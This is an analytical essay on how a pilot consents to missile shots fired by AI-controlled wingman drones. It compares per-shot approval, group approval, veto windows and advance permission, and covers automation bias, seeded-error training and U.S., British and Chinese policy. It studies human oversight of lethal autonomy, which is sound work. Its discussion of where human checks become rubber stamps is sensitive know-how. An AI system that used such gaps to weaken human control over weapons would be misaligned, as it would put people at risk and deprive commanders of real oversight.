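Defenders of fast approvals can reply that this standard is too high for any long-range shot. A pilot firing from their own fighter also shoots at a symbol on a display, and often relies on a controller to identify the target, as American crews did in 1991. If those were real decisions, it seems unfair to call approving a wingman's shot a rubber stamp just because the pilot cannot inspect every sensor.

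Recent friendly-fire losses support part of this reply. On March 2, 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. CENTCOM attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later reporting pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 that may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed that account. If that account is right, a pilot with full control of the weapons made the same error three times.

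An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, because of what the command's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The public account does not identify the other aircraft or the range, so the case offers little evidence about consent, but it does show that identification errors still happen in a modern air force.

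Approved wingman shots should therefore be compared with shots that crews take themselves, but there are no public figures on how often either kind is wrong. An approval process that let through one wrong shot in 500 would be alarming if crews made that mistake once in 5,000 shots, but an improvement if they made it once in 50.

The reply is also right that a decision can begin long before the request. Suppose a pilot has watched a formation take off from an enemy base, heard a controller declare it hostile and planned which aircraft to attack first. The final "yes" might take two seconds and still be a real decision, because the pilot has already done most of the thinking.

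This defence is much weaker for a target the pilot has not been following. A pilot who fires from their own jet has usually pointed the radar, watched the track form and chosen the target. With a wingman, software may do all of that and then give the pilot its conclusion. Hawley notes that operators who monitor automation are slower to notice an abnormal situation and take longer to regain control. A queue of requests would make this worse, because the pilot cannot have followed every target equally well.

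It also matters whether the pilot's knowledge is independent of the software's. When the wingman labels an aircraft hostile, a controller who has separately tracked that aircraft from an enemy airfield provides a real check. But if the controller's screen shows the wingman's own track, passed along the datalink, the controller will agree with the label even when it is wrong, and the pilot could feel well informed while having only one source.

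A fast approval can still be a real decision. It is most likely to be one when the pilot already knew about the target from a source other than the wingman, and least likely when the pilot first learns of the target from the request.

### Showing the evidence and the doubt

The obvious remedy is to include the reasons for the identification in the request. With "Hostile: engine signature and take-off from enemy base", the pilot has evidence to check. If the request says only "Hostile: no transponder reply", the pilot can see that the identification is weak. A missing reply was also much of the case for treating the Tornado as hostile.

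Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs get people to think critically about a system's advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A display reading "94% hostile" might do that if the pilot could not tell where the number came from, or if only 80% of aircraft with that score turned out to be hostile.

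The cadets responded differently to advisers that had been tested more, which suggests that military users can adjust their trust when they learn how reliable a source is. But the experiment did not measure whether displaying uncertainty would help a pilot catch more wrong requests.

Reading evidence takes time. The German pilots in Dudek's study took longer over exchanges in which the software pointed out possible problems. If an extra line of evidence added two seconds to each eight-second decision, the pilot in the earlier example could approve three shots in the window instead of four. Showing the pilot the evidence before the final request would save some of that time, as long as the request highlighted anything that had changed.

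### Making the pilot choose

Another remedy is to prevent the pilot from approving a shot without looking at the target. The pilot might have to select the aircraft on the map instead of pressing a general "approve" button, or declare its identity before the software shows its own label. In the aircraft identification experiments, people had to answer before they received advice. That may have protected them from automation bias, but the experiments had no comparison group that received the advice first, so the benefit has not been measured.

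More human participation may not always lead to better decisions. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an older laboratory experiment that did not involve air combat, people and a computer performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Letting the automation select among the options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

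An added step, such as selecting the target before every shot, may also soon become as automatic as pressing a button. A second step is no safeguard if the person taking it misunderstands what it does, as happened with the launchers on standby. The step should take little time when the request is good and be hard to complete when it is wrong. Selecting the target on a map, for example, might catch a swapped track but would not reveal a false identity.

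### Seeding errors in training

The most direct way for instructors to measure rubber-stamping is to insert wrong requests into simulated missions without warning. The pilot might get a request to fire at a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, or at a track whose number has just moved to another aircraft.

After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", Hawley reported in 2007. An Army inquiry had criticised the existing training for its rote drills. The Army later added similar incidents to the training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Neither report gives a figure for how much the new training helped.

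Seeded tests must include many errors to show that a pilot rarely misses one. Suppose a pilot catches all 30 wrong requests in a series of simulations. A pilot with a true miss rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of doing the same (0.9^30), so the result shows, with roughly 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

| Seeded errors, all caught | The miss rate is probably below | Total requests needed if 2% are wrong |
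|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 500 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |

Few pilots could work through 15,000 realistic requests. Instructors could shorten the test by making half the requests wrong, but pilots would soon start looking for errors, and their scores would overstate how alert they would be in combat. Pooling results from many pilots would give a more precise average but would hide the few who approve almost anything.

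The test must also count refusals of good requests, since a pilot who refused everything would catch all 30 errors. It must cover different kinds of error too, because a pilot who catches 30 swapped tracks might still miss a friendly fighter flying into the missile's path.

Seeding false requests in the simulator takes no time away from a real fight. Doing it in combat would be reckless, because a false request would distract the pilot from real threats, and a software fault could turn a mistaken approval into a launch.

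### Logs, reviews and tighter control

Records of each request and the pilot's response time matter for legal accountability, and they are also an easy way to look for rubber-stamping. A reviewer would have reason to worry if a pilot took two seconds over every request, including those with weak evidence. Slowing down for the doubtful requests would be a good sign. Neither pattern is proof, since the pilot may have studied some of the targets before the requests arrived.

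An investigation that checks only whether people followed the rules can miss problems with the rules themselves. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the Patriot crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. That was a fair finding about the crew, but it left open whether those procedures allowed them to make a real decision.

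Reviews can also be too harsh. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters, arguing that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the officer had acted as the Army had trained its crews to act. A useful review would track both wrong shots and lost shots. Pilots who expect punishment only for wrong shots may refuse too many good ones, and if commanders complain only about lost shots, pilots will learn to approve.

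Commanders can also require approval from someone with a wider view of the battle. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. American Patriots fired no more missiles in that war, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles. Hawley says there is often too little time to get such permission before a ballistic missile must be stopped, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. In air combat, a second approval that took ten seconds would use up a quarter of the 40-second window, or all the time available when an enemy appeared late.

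## Approving each shot compared with other forms of consent

Per-shot consent is the only common form that requires a new human decision before every missile launch. It also gives up the most shots when many targets come within range at once. With six targets and a 40-second launch window, one pilot could approve four shots. Looser forms of consent would let the wingmen fire at all six, but the pilot could stop few or none of the mistakes. Whether per-shot consent is worth the lost shots depends largely on how often the software picks a wrong target, and nobody has published that figure.

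### Five arrangements

A pilot could approve each missile, or approve each target and let the wingman choose the timing and the number of missiles. One approval could also cover a specific group, such as an enemy flight. With a veto window, the wingman announces a shot and fires unless the pilot objects in time. With advance permission, a pilot or commander sets conditions before the fight, and the wingman attacks any aircraft that meets them. The conditions might include an area, a time limit or a weapons control order such as "weapons tight", which allows fire only at aircraft identified as hostile.

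| The human approves | What the human knows at that moment | Decisions for six targets | If the pilot is busy or dead | Probable Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each missile | The target, shooter and weapon, shortly before launch | At least six | The wingman holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Each target | The target, but not when the wingman will fire or how often | Six | The wingman attacks only targets the pilot has already approved | Semi-autonomous |
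| A specific group | The formation, but perhaps not every aircraft in it | One | The wingmen attack the group only if the pilot has already approved it | Semi-autonomous |
| Nothing, but can veto | What the software is about to attack, if the pilot looks | None to fire, up to six to stop | The wingman fires | Autonomous, unless the pilot chose the targets earlier |
| A set of conditions | The plan and the expected situation, but not the aircraft | One, before the fight | The wingman fires at whatever meets the conditions | Autonomous |

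The veto window is the hardest form of consent to classify, because the wingman is probably still semi-autonomous if the pilot has already chosen the target and can only veto the moment of firing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "semi-autonomous" with "human in the loop". Under that usage, an official who promises a human in the loop could mean that a person will approve each missile, each target or each group of targets.

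These categories don't address what happens if the pilot dies. A target stays approved unless the software cancels the approval when the fighter goes silent, so a wingman could attack on the orders of a pilot who died half a minute earlier. Commanders might want the attack to go ahead if other crews were still in danger, but nobody would be left to notice that the situation had changed.

### Six targets and four wingmen

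Suppose six enemy fighters enter the launch window together. One pilot has four wingmen with two missiles each, and plans to fire one missile at each target. As in the queue of five requests, the launch window lasts 40 seconds, the link delay is three seconds and each approval takes eight seconds. Approving the whole group takes 12 seconds, and the veto window lasts 20 seconds. These times are all illustrative.

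In the table, a wrong shot counts as stoppable if the pilot has eight seconds to study it before launch or if the missile cannot be launched without approval.

| Form of consent | Targets attacked in time | Last launch | Wrong shots the pilot could stop, out of six | Targets attacked if the pilot spends the first 15 seconds evading a missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each missile | 4 | 35 seconds, at 39 km | 6 | 2 |
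| Each target | 4 | 35 seconds, at 39 km | 6, but not second missiles | 2 |
| A specific group | 6 | 15 seconds, at 51 km | 0, unless a quick look is enough | 6 |
| Veto window | 6 | 20 seconds, at 48 km | 2 | 6 |
| Advance permission | 6 | Immediately, at 60 km | 0 | 6 |

Approving targets seems no faster than approving missiles, but the pilot can start sooner. If the pilot starts 20 seconds before the window opens, the sixth approval arrives after 31 seconds and the wingmen can attack all six targets. A pilot could approve missiles early too, but those approvals would be more likely to be out of date by launch.

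With group approval, the pilot spends about two seconds on each aircraft. That may be enough for a formation that a surveillance crew has followed since take-off, but it is probably too little time to notice that one of six aircraft is a friendly fighter with a faulty transponder.

The value of a veto depends on its length. If the window lasts *V* seconds, the number of shots the pilot can study in time to stop them is

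(*V* − 3) ÷ 8

rounded down. A ten-second veto window gives the pilot no time to study even one shot properly. Studying all six would take 51 seconds, which is longer than the whole launch window. Calling a pilot a supervisor in a ten-second window would therefore be misleading, although the pilot could still stop an error that was obvious at a glance.

Whether two more shots justify giving up those checks depends on how many targets are wrong. Suppose a share *p* of the targets is wrong and an eight-second look always catches the error. Compared with per-shot consent, advance permission adds 2(1 − *p*) good shots and 6*p* wrong ones. If 2% of targets are wrong, the wingmen gain about 16 good shots for each extra wrong one. If 10% are wrong, they gain only three.

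If a wrong shot does ten times as much harm as a lost good one, advance permission is the better choice when fewer than about 3% of targets are wrong. If a wrong shot does a hundred times as much harm, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The higher weight could be reasonable. Gallego warned that a friendly-fire incident could lead other countries to restrict American access, bases or overflight, and that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause one.

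This calculation overstates the benefit of per-shot consent because real pilots will miss some errors. A pilot who caught none of them would reduce the wingmen's fire from six shots to four without making any of the four safer. But the calculation also assumes six targets at once. With four or fewer, the pilot could approve every shot in the window, and looser consent would mainly save time.

### The Air Force's rule and Frank Kendall's objection

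The U.S. Air Force calls human oversight "a foundational principle" of its wingman programme. Its July 2026 wording best fits approval of each shot, though it could also allow approval by target or group. It rules out letting the software choose the target while a human has a limited time to veto the shot.

Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, argued against waiting for a human. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could supervise the software but added that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose". Taken literally, this also counts against a veto window, since a veto is an intervention.

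In May 2024 Kendall flew in an F-16 controlled by AI software. Afterwards he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*. Fortune's version of the same Associated Press story (2024) also reports his assurance that humans would always have oversight when weapons are used. Both remarks can be true if "oversight" means setting limits and watching rather than approving each shot.

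By July 2026 Kendall was saying that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", "but you got to be confident of that". Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that Kendall wanted the machine to start out better than a human at their best. This position is more defensible than the one from 2023, because tests could show whether the software meets that standard.

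Kendall's examples do not show that AI can reliably identify a distant aircraft. The F-16's software kept to a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet during a mock dogfight and went straight back into the manoeuvre each time it reached that height. This is good evidence about flying, where the aircraft can measure its own height, but the evidence needed to identify a distant aircraft may be missing or wrong. Kendall also expected AI to be perfect at deciding whether to shoot pop-up targets on a rifle range, but the range's organisers have already decided which targets are hostile.

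The warning "you will lose" is also too strong as a general rule. In the worked example, the hit comes five seconds later, which is a handicap but not always fatal. The warning is more convincing for surprise contacts and for formations large enough to overwhelm the pilot.

Kendall has described simulations in which pilots with wingmen were "beating the crap out of" those without them and losing no crewed fighters, according to C4ISRNET. These results would be very useful if the account explained how the simulated wingmen got permission to fire. If they needed a pilot's approval for each shot, the results would undercut Kendall's own warning from 2023. Kendall called simulations of this kind "man-in-the-loop", but that means people sat in the simulated cockpits, which doesn't show who approved the shots.

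Serving officers also want faster decisions. Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Cropsey, who warned in December 2026 about drowning pilots in data, wants to raise the Air Force's "decision velocity". But Cropsey also cautions the team that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt".

The argument from speed is stronger if the enemy does not wait for human approval. The White House memorandum of June 2026 accuses unnamed competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper on military software, describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, yet also concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone. Its evidence comes mostly from small drones and strikes on ground targets, which are a weak guide to how an enemy fighter force would control its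 missiles.

### Meaningful human control

Human Rights Watch wants the law to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It wants other autonomous weapons to stay under meaningful control. It prefers "control" to the Pentagon's "judgment" because control covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act".

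By that standard, pressing an approval button is not enough if the pilot approves requests without judging them. Advance permission would probably fail too, unless the conditions were so narrow that they effectively picked out particular aircraft. A veto window would be hard to defend when the pilot was too busy to check the proposed shot.

It is less clear whether group approval meets the standard, which does not specify how many aircraft a person can meaningfully consider in 12 seconds. Human Rights Watch criticises the Pentagon for never defining "appropriate" judgment, but "meaningful" is similarly undefined.

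It is also unclear how a ban on targeting people would apply to a crewed fighter, because it is a machine with a person inside. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for local defence against equipment "may be legitimate". An enemy drone would fit that exception more easily, and Kendall expects air battles between uncrewed aircraft. Even then, a wingman could mistake a friendly crewed jet for an enemy drone, so the target's identity would still need to be checked.

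DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control as its standard. DiNapoli grants that the phrase "human in the loop" has an obvious appeal because it describes people's relation to automated processes simply. The six-target case supports the complaint that the phrase is too simple. Both forms of approval put a human in the loop, but the pilot studies each target for eight seconds when approving each missile and only two when approving the whole group.

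According to Fortune, the International Committee of the Red Cross objects more broadly to "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Software that made fewer mistakes than pilots would meet Kendall's condition but would not remove this objection. Better test data would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about who should decide to kill.

### Judgment before the fight

Another view is that people can exercise judgment well before a wingman fires. The Congressional Research Service explains that American policy requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who limited a wingman to one area for 20 minutes could meet that requirement without approving any shot.

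A good argument for advance permission is that a commander planning a mission may have hours to study the intelligence and consult lawyers, while the pilot in the six-target case has eight seconds and may be under attack. But the commander cannot know that a friendly fighter's transponder will fail that afternoon. Advance permission is therefore safest where the conditions rule out most mistakes, as they might over a stretch of sea with no civil traffic or friendly aircraft.

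In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose a model in which commanders set the mission's limits and ethical boundaries beforehand, but choosing and engaging a target still require "immediate human evaluation and approval". Supervisors in the field can also override the system. Annett and Giordano concede that this causes delay but argue that the delay can lead to "more accurate discernment".

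For a long-range missile shot, the delay helps only if the pilot has evidence worth weighing or receives some during the delay. Annett and Giordano offer no experiment to show how often it helps.

If people make the important decisions earlier, software can influence those decisions earlier too. A commander who quickly accepts a computer's list of targets could rubber-stamp an entire mission before take-off. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, even if that software isn't aboard the aircraft that fires. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

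### British and Chinese policy

Britain's stated policy allows forms of consent other than approval of each shot. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that this could mean live supervision or limits set on the system in advance. A British wingman authorised in advance to fire might therefore comply with the policy, depending on how tight the limits were.

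China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would still allow wingmen that fire without a pilot's approval. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described them by five features, including the absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. A wingman that a pilot could recall would not match that description, even if it chose its own targets. The paper does not cover the rules Chinese pilots would follow in combat.

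### Building a record before delegating

Per-shot consent could also help show whether looser consent would be safe, because the requests and replies record each shot the software proposed and whether a person approved it. Kendall told the July 2026 roundtable that the Air Force has to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through exercises and simulations. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes plans to use the wingmen in Emerald Flag, which would show how they work with crewed aircraft on a larger scale.

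Exercises are better than combat for scoring the software and the pilot because the organisers know the identity of every aircraft. In combat, nobody may ever learn whether a refused target was hostile.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 is wrong, the Air Force would need about 3,000 requests in a row without an error, or 750 flights at four requests per flight. Simulators could produce the requests much faster, but they would test the software only against the kinds of confusion their designers had thought to include.

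The software may also change before the record is complete. Kendall recalled that the F-16's testers could run a million simulations overnight and fly with adjusted software the next day. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A thousand good requests from last month's version would be some evidence about the new version, but would not prove that it was equally safe.

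### The first hard fight

Commanders might abandon per-shot consent as soon as they started losing aircraft because of it. They could do so with their existing wingmen by changing a software setting and issuing a new order. Air defence provides a precedent, since Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have long had automatic modes for threats too fast or numerous for people to handle (Breaking Defense, 2024).

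The easiest step would be to have pilots approve targets or groups of targets instead of each missile. The wingman would probably remain semi-autonomous, so this step would not need senior review. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and of waivers under it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but this step would involve neither. Pilots might also find it natural, because "Attack that group" resembles the "high-level directives" that *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes from the October 2026 test flight.

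Kendall worries about the opposite reaction, that the Air Force might use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat" from using the wingmen. The restrictions on Patriot batteries after the second shootdown of 2003 are a precedent for such a retreat. A force could loosen its consent requirements after losing aircraft, then tighten them sharply after shooting down one of its own.

The Air Force could reduce both risks by deciding before a war who may relax the rule, how far and for how long, and by training pilots under the relaxed version. If pilots have practised only per-shot consent, they will first use a looser form in the combat that made it necessary.

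The relaxed version can keep some individual checks. Suppose a surveillance crew has already tracked three of the six targets from an enemy airfield. The pilot could approve those three as a group in 12 seconds, then spend eight seconds on each of the others. With three seconds of link delay, the last approval would arrive after 39 seconds, one second before the window closed. The wingmen could attack all six targets, and the pilot would have had a full look at the three whose identity was most in doubt.
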